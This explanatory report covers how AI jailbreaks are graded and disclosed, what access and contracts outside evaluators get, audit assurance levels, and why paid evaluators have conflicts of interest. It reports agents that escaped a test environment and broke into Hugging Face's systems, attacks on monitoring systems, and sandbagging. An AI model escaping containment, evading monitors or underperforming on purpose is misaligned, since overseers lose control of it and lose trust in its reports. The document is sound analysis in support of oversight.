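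After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. If each step were fourfold, grading a CJS-4 jailbreak as CJS-2 would understate its severity sixteenfold.

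The grader adds up scores on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- **Breadth:** on how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working cyber-attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

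If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. On Anthropic's account of the facts, Amazon's technique would apparently get that grade, because other models could do the same things. Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that enabled a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but one that enables a model to find it today gains the attacker nothing.

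This is a sensible measure of risk, but it can give a developer a reason to delay. A jailbreak that would be graded serious in June may be graded minor in December if rivals have released stronger models in the meantime. Weak safeguards at one company could also lower grades at another, if graders count whatever a competitor's poorly protected model provides as already available.

The discoverability score has a similar weakness. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero, and a public one gets the full score. But the reporter's silence doesn't show that nobody else has found the technique, because a criminal who had found it would also keep quiet.

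Graders may raise the total at their discretion, for example when the jailbreak is more dangerous combined with other unfixed flaws, but they may not lower it. This stops a company from reducing an embarrassing score at the end, but the company can still give low scores on the four questions at the start, and the draft names nobody outside the developer to check those scores.

CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models from across the industry and grade them. Its criteria resemble Anthropic's but add "depth", which is whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an agent carrying out a long task. Before Fable 5's release, for example, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend it to agents.

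If this process had existed in June, officials could have learned whether other models had the same abilities before issuing the order. But a government isn't a neutral grader either. The administration was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic. CNAS would also let the agencies authorise publication, so governments could keep embarrassing findings secret, as companies can now.

### Whether such cases make developers more open

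After the Fable 5 case, Anthropic became more open about cyber jailbreaks. It published the draft scale and opened the channel for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks without an NDA. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, to let officials test the fixes, and to have staff monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic runs an open channel for cyber and a closed one for biology because of outside pressure, not the severity of the risk.

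The openness has not spread far. Anthropic's biology bounty kept its NDA, and so did OpenAI's when the company doubled the prize nine days after the export controls ended. Pressure may not be the whole explanation, because a successful biology jailbreak can produce answers that are dangerous to publish even after the developer has repaired the flaw. But that danger can't fully explain why participants are not allowed to describe repaired jailbreaks in general terms.

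A developer could also draw the opposite lesson from the case and give fewer partners access, or make them promise not to contact officials. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, yet its report helped take Anthropic's newest model off the market for nearly three weeks. There is no evidence that any developer has imposed such restrictions because of Fable 5, but a clause against contacting officials could easily stay hidden in a private contract.

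Whether companies report minor jailbreaks depends largely on how governments respond to them. Suppose a company learns of ten minor jailbreaks a year, and reporting each one carries a 5% chance of a shutdown that costs $100 million (all invented figures). Reporting them all would have an expected cost of $50 million a year, which is a strong reason to keep them quiet. If the government acted only on serious jailbreaks, the company could report minor ones at almost no risk. A severity scale that officials trusted would therefore encourage more reporting than another unpredictable ban.

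### Published grades, appeals and limited embargoes

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to publish its grading rubric in enough detail for an expert in the field to apply it. Anthropic's draft rubric is a start, but it covers only cybersecurity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. If a developer overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

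Researchers would mostly appeal when they had a strong case, so if the expert raised 12 of 20 appealed grades, that would not mean the company undergrades 60% of all reports. Similar results over many rounds of appeals would still be hard for the company to dismiss.

The two authors propose a narrower NDA that covers full prompts and harmful answers. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had repaired the flaw or a set period had passed. The set period is essential because a company could otherwise prolong the embargo by never repairing the flaw. Researchers would also be free to warn governments and other affected developers from the start.

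The proposed statistics would show how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the repairs took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually leave this to their clearing house, but developers could begin on their own. They would also need to publish the number of testers, because otherwise companies that invite more scrutiny would look less safe. Suppose one company confirms 40 jailbreaks from 400 testers and another confirms five from 20. The first has eight times as many jailbreaks, but the second has two and a half times as many per tester.

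### Transluce's 60-day rule

An evaluator can also announce its own terms in advance, as Transluce, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, did on 27 August 2026. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce normally reports security vulnerabilities to the developer before publication and handles behavioural flaws case by case.

Transluce classes a flaw as a security vulnerability if it can reproduce the flaw, people widely agree that the flaw is undesirable, malicious users could soon do real harm with it, and a specific and feasible repair exists. Most weaknesses in safeguards don't qualify, but Transluce includes the most severe, such as universal jailbreaks and those related to cyber-attacks or biological weapons. For behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation and hate speech, Transluce considers whether the developer is likely to repair them and whether early publication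 would help people choose a safer product.

Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days after telling the developer about a security vulnerability in a publicly available system before publishing it. It will agree to wait longer only if the developer is trying in good faith to fix it. For example, if Transluce reported a universal biology jailbreak on 1 September, it could publish by 31 October even if the developer never replied. In the meantime, it could warn other companies whose models might have the same weakness.

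Sixty days seems long enough for many repairs. Anthropic took less than three weeks to block the technique in Amazon's report, although it had an unusually strong reason to hurry. A universal jailbreak that exploits a basic weakness of the model could take much longer to repair. It may even have no feasible repair, and so fail the policy's third condition. If it were treated as a behavioural flaw, it might be published with no advance notice to the developer.

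An exception lets Transluce withhold information that would do more harm than good, so it could describe the biology jailbreak without publishing the prompt or the answers. It may also remove personal information and keep some attacks unpublished to test whether a repair works.

Another exception lets Transluce withhold advance notice from developers that have no reasonable safe-harbour policy or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives companies a reason to treat researchers better. But if Transluce published a serious attack without notice, the company's users and the wider public would bear some of the risk.

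Binding agreements can also override the policy's 60-day deadline. If Transluce accepts special access under an NDA, it promises only to follow the spirit of its policy as far as the contract allows. The deadline is therefore firmest for systems that Transluce can test without special access.

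## What access and contracts allow outside evaluators to see and say

An evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model, or a version without safeguards, needs the developer's consent, and the developer can attach conditions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that developers usually grant such access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published.

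Even when nobody intends to hide anything, an evaluator with too little access can miss a dangerous capability or overstate one, and a confidentiality clause can keep a correct finding private.

### The model and its safeguards

Developers often keep changing a model while evaluators test it. If the model improves before release, the evaluators may miss a capability that customers will get. If the developer removes a dangerous ability, the evaluators' report will overstate the danger. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a model can change significantly during four weeks of testing before release. They also want evaluators to keep access to the tested version after a newer one replaces it, so that others can repeat the work and the developer can't publicise only its best run.

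Some evaluators get no access before release and have to test the commercial product. Its safeguards may hide what the model can do, and by the time the evaluators discover a dangerous ability, the public can already use the model.

Evaluators who can switch the safeguards off avoid that problem, but readers may overestimate the danger by assuming that customers can get the same results. Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks with its classifiers off and 5% with them on (invented figures). The 60% indicates what someone with a good jailbreak could achieve, and the 5% what an ordinary user can. A developer that publishes only the 5% makes its model look safer than it would be after a successful attack.

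Evaluators who test safeguards can learn more if they see how the classifiers respond internally. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, along with details of their design, known weaknesses and scores. With that help, testers should find attacks sooner than a criminal could. Testing with this access is a good way to find flaws before release, but the hours it takes are a poor estimate of the work a criminal would face.

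### Time and computing power

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week at most. The researchers argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can try basic prompts and existing tests but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

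Evaluators who have too little time mostly miss findings. The universal jailbreak that took 100 hours to find in one of Anthropic's bounty rounds would have taken a single tester twelve and a half eight-hour days, so that tester would have had time to find it in 20 working days but not in five. Haste can also lead evaluators to overstate a danger, because they may not have time to check whether a surprising success was a fluke or a scoring mistake.

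Longer tests take up more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The model is also more likely to change during a longer test, so the extra time helps most if the developer freezes the version under test or lets the evaluators repeat their main tests on the final version.

Limits on computing power cause similar errors. If a developer restricts the number of requests, an evaluator may have too few results to distinguish a real ability from luck. An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will fail five attempts in a row about 59% of the time. A very large computing budget can cause the opposite error if readers assume that any criminal could afford the same. Evaluators can avoid both misunderstandings by reporting how much computing power they used and how the score changed with it.

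### The model's workings and the developer's data

Evaluators with black-box access can send requests to a model and read its answers, sometimes with the reasoning it writes before answering. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal calculations and may let evaluators train the model further on their own examples. White-box access lets them examine and change those calculations directly.

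The written reasoning can help an evaluator tell a refusal from a real inability. Probabilities can reduce the number of requests an evaluator needs. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and an evaluator with grey-box access can read these probabilities. If the correct option has a probability of 30%, the evaluator can learn that figure from one request. An evaluator who can see only the answers would need about 320 of them to estimate it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

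Further training can bring out abilities that a model's safety training conceals, and white-box methods may reveal sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test). Evaluators without these tools are more likely to miss something. But the evidence for white-box methods comes from open-weight models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried these methods on a closed commercial model. Further training can also overstate the risk from a product that users can't retrain.

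The developer's records can help evaluators tell whether a model scored poorly on a subject because a hidden instruction told it to avoid that subject, or scored well because it had memorized test questions in its training data. Developers sometimes offer a brief assurance instead of the records. OpenAI once told METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but METR could not verify this.

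Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. A developer that sees them could train its next model to handle just those questions, and the next score would then overstate the improvement. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that current methods protect evaluators' tests particularly poorly, and explore cryptography and secure hardware as remedies. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. Three Google DeepMind researchers wrote that this guarantee will matter most for cybersecurity tests and evaluations by government bodies.

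### The right to publish

Even after a successful evaluation, the contract may prevent the public from learning the result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists four options for disclosure: no public information, a statement that the evaluation took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Under the second option, a developer could announce that experts had examined its safeguards without revealing that the experts had broken them.

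Developers have good reasons to remove trade secrets and working attacks from a report before publication. But a broad right to remove "sensitive" material could also let them cut findings that are merely embarrassing. Charnock, Williams and colleagues therefore recommend a narrow right to redact. The evaluator would keep control of the text and tell readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions. Readers would then know that something important was missing if, for example, the description of the only successful attack had been removed.

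Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public could receive a summary while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, get the full report. This would let people with authority over the developer act on findings that are too dangerous to publish. Customers would still depend on the summary, so it would need to state how serious the withheld findings were.

### Three levels of access

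Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues combine these terms into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Several versions, including one without safety training; written reasoning; classifiers on or off | Subjects in the training data, hidden instructions, how well the safeguards perform | At least 20 working days |
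| AL2 | Further training, output probabilities, classifier responses | Settings of the deployed product, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Full view of internal calculations, direct tests of the classifiers | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports, classifier thresholds | More than 20 working days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for step-changes in capability or when a release depends on the results. They think the levels match three standards in the EU code: best practice, the state of the art, and methods more innovative than the state of the art. They accept that others may read the code differently, and that developers may give evaluators more access than they disclose.

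A one-week evaluation doesn't reach even AL1, which requires at least 20 working days, however much of the model the evaluator can see. It is less clear what AL1 achieves, because Charnock and colleagues say evaluators at this level have too little time to design their own tests, yet they set the same minimum for AL2. In practice, the two levels differ in the tools and information evaluators get. Charnock and colleagues believe developers could offer AL2 today, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain.

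Without such safeguards, deeper access would create security risks. Someone could use output probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without safety training to help with a cyber-attack. A leaked report on a classifier's weaknesses could help criminals get past it. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally pass ideas between them.

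Charnock and colleagues propose safeguards that other industries already use. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators run approved kinds of tests through a controlled connection. It can give them accounts that expire automatically, limit each evaluator to the information their task requires, and record which files they open. For the most sensitive material, it can vet the evaluators and have them read documents on site under escort.

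They also recommend non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). An NDA protects trade secrets, but a broad one can also stop the evaluator from reporting results. The technical and physical measures don't have this drawback, so a developer that adopts them has less need for a broad NDA.

### How much confidence an audit deserves

Brundage and colleagues use a separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), to describe how much confidence an auditor's conclusions deserve. Brundage heads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent AI audits. The scale covers the whole company as well as the model, because a well-defended public product is little evidence that the model itself is safe from theft.

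| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several model versions, plus some internal information about one system | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, safety documents, past incidents, staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any process or decision | Possibly early 2027 |
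| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and hardware, through several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Possibly late 2027 |

An auditor at AAL-1 can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious failures in the safeguards. The auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it, and would probably miss an undisclosed model or an ability that is hard to elicit. Some industries wouldn't call such a short review an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model under review is the one on sale. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but auditors may not detect deliberate deception until AAL-3 or AAL-4.

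If a developer claims that nobody has found a universal jailbreak in its model, an AAL-1 auditor could spend three weeks trying to find one and report the outcome. An AAL-2 auditor could also repeat some of the developer's safeguard tests and look at records of past incidents. An AAL-3 auditor, who has authority to examine any process, could compare the claim with every jailbreak report the company had received and the grade it had given each one. If staff had wrongly graded a universal jailbreak as minor, only the AAL-3 auditor would have a good chance of discovering it.

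A high assurance level means that the auditor has good grounds for the conclusion, even if the conclusion is that the company's safeguards are terrible. Companies might advertise the level as if it were a mark for safety, so it should always appear next to the conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-3 and AAL-4 still need technical research, and the dates in the table assumed that heavy investment would begin soon. The paper has more than 40 authors, many from organisations that would carry out such audits or train the people who do. They know the practical obstacles well but would also benefit if these audits became more common.

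### Minimum conditions and developers' discretion

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose launch event included speakers from Transluce, METR, AVERI and SecureBio, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets "minimum operating conditions" for independent third-party evaluations. The first version dates from December 2025. One condition, which Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues quote, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated".

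AEF-1 matches the access evaluators need to the claim they make. An evaluator who says that a model can't help with cyber-attacks would need a version that doesn't refuse. One who says that a model's classifiers resist attack would need them running as they do in the product. AEF-1 also recommends that evaluators receive, where relevant, the model's hidden instructions, information about its training, the developer's existing test results and any known vulnerabilities. If customers can retrain a model, evaluators should be able to as well.

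The weakness of AEF-1 is the word "sufficient". As Charnock and colleagues point out, the standard doesn't specify when an evaluator needs each kind of access, so a developer and an evaluator could both claim to meet it on quite different terms, and outsiders would struggle to check. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applies AEF-1 to evaluation projects described in public documents, but has to infer access and independence from indirect signs because the contract terms are secret. A detail missing from those documents may simply not have been written down. If evaluators published the relevant clauses with their results, readers could judge whether the access was sufficient.

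Developers describe a more modest role for outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that its members' internal teams usually assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards. Outside assessments can complement both stages "where appropriate", by confirming results, adding independent methods or supplying expertise. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies provide for outside tests "as appropriate", and OpenAI's does so "when available and feasible".

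A company that follows such a policy can decide for each model whether to invite an evaluator at all, and AEF-1 applies only once it has invited one. A developer could therefore follow both and still offer excellent terms for the evaluations it expects to go well, while not inviting evaluators for the others.

Illinois has narrowed that gap for the largest companies. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, developers of the most capable models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. The annual audits will check whether a company complies with the law, which requires it, among other things, to publish how it uses outside parties to assess its safeguards against catastrophic risks. An auditor could therefore confirm, without attacking the model, that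 a company had followed its published plan.

### What evaluation reports leave out

Readers can apply these scales only if a report states the terms of the evaluation. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on leading AI systems published between 2023 and early 2025, some by developers and others by outside evaluators. It scored each report on nine components, giving zero points for no information, one for minimal information and two for a comprehensive account. The scores measure the reporting, not the quality of the tests.

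The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on their limitations (1.30), followed by what they had evaluated (1.25) and how (1.15). They scored much lower on access and resources (0.35) and on the integrity of the process (0.15), which covers how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest and their contracts. Only seven of the 20 reports described the evaluators' access, computing power or time at all, and none of the seven got full marks for it.

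Only three reports, all from the developers Cohere and Google, gave any details about selection, conflicts or contracts, and those details mostly concerned people hired to provide a human comparison for the model's scores. None of the seven reports from outside evaluators scored any points for this component, and only three of them scored for access. The outside evaluators were best placed to explain their contracts but said nothing about them, perhaps because the contracts forbade disclosure or because nobody expected it.

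No report stated when its findings would expire, for example after a certain amount of further training. Without that information, a customer might rely on a test of last year's model. Scores could also differ greatly between reports from the same developer. Google DeepMind's four documents scored between 0.56 and 1.44.

The sample Staufer and colleagues chose is small and not random. It also predates AEF-1, so newer reports may do better. At the time, only two of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that the researchers examined required or recommended reporting the evaluators' access and resources.

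The researchers propose that every report explain its methods, assumptions and limitations, and include an audit card. This is a checklist covering who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, their access and resources, the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Completing the card would burden small organisations, and readers couldn't always verify the answers. But even a false answer would be useful later, because someone who discovered the truth could use it to hold the evaluator accountable.

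Governments are also issuing guidance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to explain why they developed a test, which risks it addresses and in what contexts the results apply. The reports in the sample already covered these topics better than they covered access or contracts. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include AISI, produced its first guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*. AISI expects that agreement among the members will make evaluations easier to compare.

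### Three evaluations in 2026

In March 2026, METR sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks. The evaluator attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock, Williams and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer, meaning that the evaluator had access similar to an employee's. The assessment is hard to place on the assurance scale because the access was unusually deep for such a short visit. The results support conclusions only about the systems the evaluator attacked, not about the rest of Anthropic's monitoring.

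METR's second visit came after OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment in July and broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating how the agents had behaved.

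The investigators could not query the model involved, so they couldn't test their explanations by putting it in a similar situation again. They also lacked direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, which could have helped them check the agents' records against what happened on the computers. Either restriction could have caused them to miss something or misread an agent's motive.

The investigators also had far too much material to read. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need 73 eight-hour days to read them. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and could have overlooked important messages or misinterpreted harmless ones. METR disclosed these limits, so readers can treat its account as well-informed but incomplete.

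In its cyber evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI could question the model directly, with the misuse classifiers switched off. That access is good for measuring what the model can do, but it can't show whether OpenAI would notice someone misusing the model or how its staff would respond. METR's investigators, by contrast, could look at what had happened inside OpenAI but could not test the model.

AISI's result is therefore better evidence of how dangerous a jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol would be, while METR's is more useful for judging whether OpenAI can contain its own agents. Neither evaluation measured how hard it is for a customer to get past the safeguards.

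### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, whom he described as key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. He promised an ongoing arrangement, which would go well beyond METR's short visits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, and the AI Evaluator Forum endorsed the idea and outlined minimum conditions for it.

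Charnock, Williams and colleagues set out what such arrangements should include. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar safety work, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any request. The evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. If that failed, the evaluators would eventually be able to take particularly serious concerns to a government.

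Their proposal begins with the risks of a company's internal use of AI. Evaluators would examine how the company monitors its agents, what it allows them to do, and whether its models show signs of deception or other unwanted aims. None of these directly concerns a customer who jailbreaks a public chatbot, but the authors want embedded evaluators to cover more areas over time, and the same access could help with the problems of grading and secrecy. Evaluators with access to incoming jailbreak reports could check whether the company had answered them, graded them consistently and repaired the flaws.

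Companies would take on some risk by having evaluators in the office, who may see trade secrets unrelated to their work or uncover misconduct that leads to lawsuits. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest supervising the evaluators, restricting what they can take away and making them wait before they join a competitor. These measures seem reasonable, but they can also weaken the evaluation. Employees may speak less freely when a supervisor is present, and a long waiting period could deter the experts the evaluators most need to recruit.

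### Closer access and dependence on the developer

An evaluator working inside a company can investigate something unexpected on the day it appears, while one working through a controlled connection may have to guess what to ask for. The case for closer access is strongest when the evidence can't leave the company, as with internal logs or a system that is still running. In only three weeks, METR's evaluator found flaws in Anthropic's monitoring that Anthropic hadn't known about.

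Working on site also makes evaluators more dependent on the company. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers have inspectors on site too, but American law gives those inspectors the right to be there. AI evaluators have so far entered by invitation. A company that dislikes a report could decline to renew the arrangement, and the evaluator would lose access that no other source could replace. Evaluators who expect this may soften their conclusions without being asked. The risk is greater if the company also chooses and pays them.

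There is no evidence that METR softened its findings at either company. It identified flaws at Anthropic and disclosed the limits of its work at OpenAI. But two short visits are a weak test, because both companies had something to gain from appearing cooperative. An evaluator that had spent two years inside a company, and had hired and trained staff for the work, would have much more to lose.

A contract can reduce this dependence by running for a fixed term, guaranteeing the evaluator's right to publish, and requiring the company to announce and explain any early termination. These clauses would make it more embarrassing to remove a critical evaluator, but the company could still wait until the term ended and choose someone else.

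Evaluators with no special access are a useful check on evaluators embedded in the company. They see less, but they can test the public product and publish without the company's permission. Suppose an outside researcher reports a universal jailbreak in March, and the embedded evaluator's report for that quarter describes the safeguards as sound. Readers could then ask both the company and the evaluator to explain the discrepancy, which they wouldn't know about if only people inside the company had tested the model.

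## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer that hires an evaluator usually also decides whether to hire it again. An evaluator that breaks a model's safeguards and publishes a damaging report may lose its next contract, so it has an incentive to find less or to word its findings more gently. The same conflict of interest exists wherever companies pay for their own inspections, and economists have measured its effects in pollution control and credit ratings. Several governments are now deciding who should hire and pay the evaluators of AI models.

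### What a critical report can cost

Suppose, using invented figures, that an evaluator expects to earn $2 million in profit from one developer over the next few years. It has a 90% chance of keeping the client if its report is mild and a 60% chance if the report is harsh, so a harsh report costs it $600,000 on average. If a mild report carries a 10% chance that someone later exposes the weakness it played down, and the damage to the evaluator's reputation would then lose it $4 million of business from other clients, the mild report costs it $400,000 on average. The evaluator therefore expects to make more money with the mild report.

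If the chance of exposure rises to 20%, softening a report has an expected cost of $800,000, and honest reporting becomes more profitable for the evaluator. Outsiders who test the public product make exposure more likely, which gives hired evaluators a financial reason to be candid.

An evaluator can soften a report without lying by choosing tests that the model is likely to pass, stopping the search early, stressing how much skill an attack took, or leaving a finding out of the public summary. Each decision may be defensible, and the evaluator may not notice that they all favour the client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

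A developer with strong safeguards may want a strict evaluator, because a good result from a lenient one won't convince customers. But this incentive exists only if customers can tell strict evaluators from lenient ones. They rarely can when reports don't explain who selected the evaluator or on what terms, and none of the seven outside evaluators' reports in Staufer and colleagues' sample explained this.

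### Evaluators that take no fee

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations and relies on donations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. A company could still respond to a critical report by not inviting METR back. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that they can keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

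The earlier calculation also applies to an evaluator that depends on access rather than profit. A non-profit that can no longer test a leading developer's unreleased models can't do the work its donors are paying for, and its best staff may move to an organisation that can. Evaluators can also depend on computing credits. One with a budget of $3 million and another $1 million in free computing would lose a quarter of its resources if the credits stopped.

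AISI is funded by the British government, so it doesn't need fees or donations, but it still depends on developers for access to unreleased models. It has nevertheless published results unfavorable to developers. It left the companies' names out of some comparisons, possibly to keep their cooperation, though security or fairness could also explain the choice.

Gray Swan has much closer commercial ties to the developers. It sells services to laboratories whose models it tests, and four developers sponsored the prizes in its autumn 2026 contest. Having several customers makes it less dependent on any one of them, but none wants an embarrassing result. Contestants see whether their own attacks work, so Gray Swan would find it hard to publish figures that contradicted their experience. It has more freedom to choose the scenarios and decide which comparisons to publish. There is no evidence that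 it has used this freedom to please its customers.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when inspectors stop depending on the companies they inspect comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to both the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system.

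The old system already had rules against cheating. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Auditors and plants still told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants that disclosed what they paid had spent 24,000 on average, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

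The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
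- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old rules. They found that 29% of audits at these plants falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low readings or violations. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, which implies a rate of about 6%.

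Plants under the new rules also polluted less. A survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, a modest fall compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so honest reports put those plants at the most risk.

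Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules and still found more truthful reporting under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. A government that only vets evaluators for competence and good character would miss much of the problem, because the same firm reports differently under different rules.

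The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which had the largest effect or whether changing who pays would be enough on its own. They argue that each change supports the others. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can undermine a flat fee by bribing the auditor. Repeat checks do little if auditors still win clients by being known as lenient, and random assignment fails if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

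### Credit ratings

Gujarat's auditors were mostly small firms selling a cheap service, and a large, well-known company might have more reason to protect its reputation. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of credit ratings, which tell investors how likely a borrower is to repay and which the borrower often pays for. The studies suggest that concern for reputation is only a partial safeguard.

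Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that two agencies gave to the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. The agencies may disagree because they use different methods, but that alone wouldn't obviously make the difference grow with the business at stake.

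Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one credit rating agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of loans. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these investments more accurately than the business-oriented team that produced the ratings, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Part of the agency therefore had better information than its customers received. An AI evaluator could reduce this risk by separating the staff who negotiate with developers from the staff who write the conclusions.

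Neither study randomly assigned anyone to a payment system, so both are weaker evidence of causation than the Gujarat experiment. They are useful mainly because they found signs of the same conflict in a wealthy, closely watched industry.

Requiring clients to change auditors every few years is a common proposal for reducing such conflicts. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported it during debate over the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Congress left it out. Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation alone may not achieve much. An auditor that has to leave one plant still wants work from others, and a reputation for leniency helps it get that work.

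### What carries over to AI

The same incentive applies to AI evaluators, but the 29% figure can't be used to estimate how often AI evaluations mislead. Some of Gujarat's auditors apparently invented results, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this.

Repeat checks are also harder for AI systems. An engineer could return to the same chimney within days and measure the same gas with the same equipment. A second AI evaluator can easily repeat a successful attack if the developer has kept that version of the model. But if the first evaluator reports finding no universal jailbreak, the result a developer would most like to advertise, the second has to run a new search that may take weeks.

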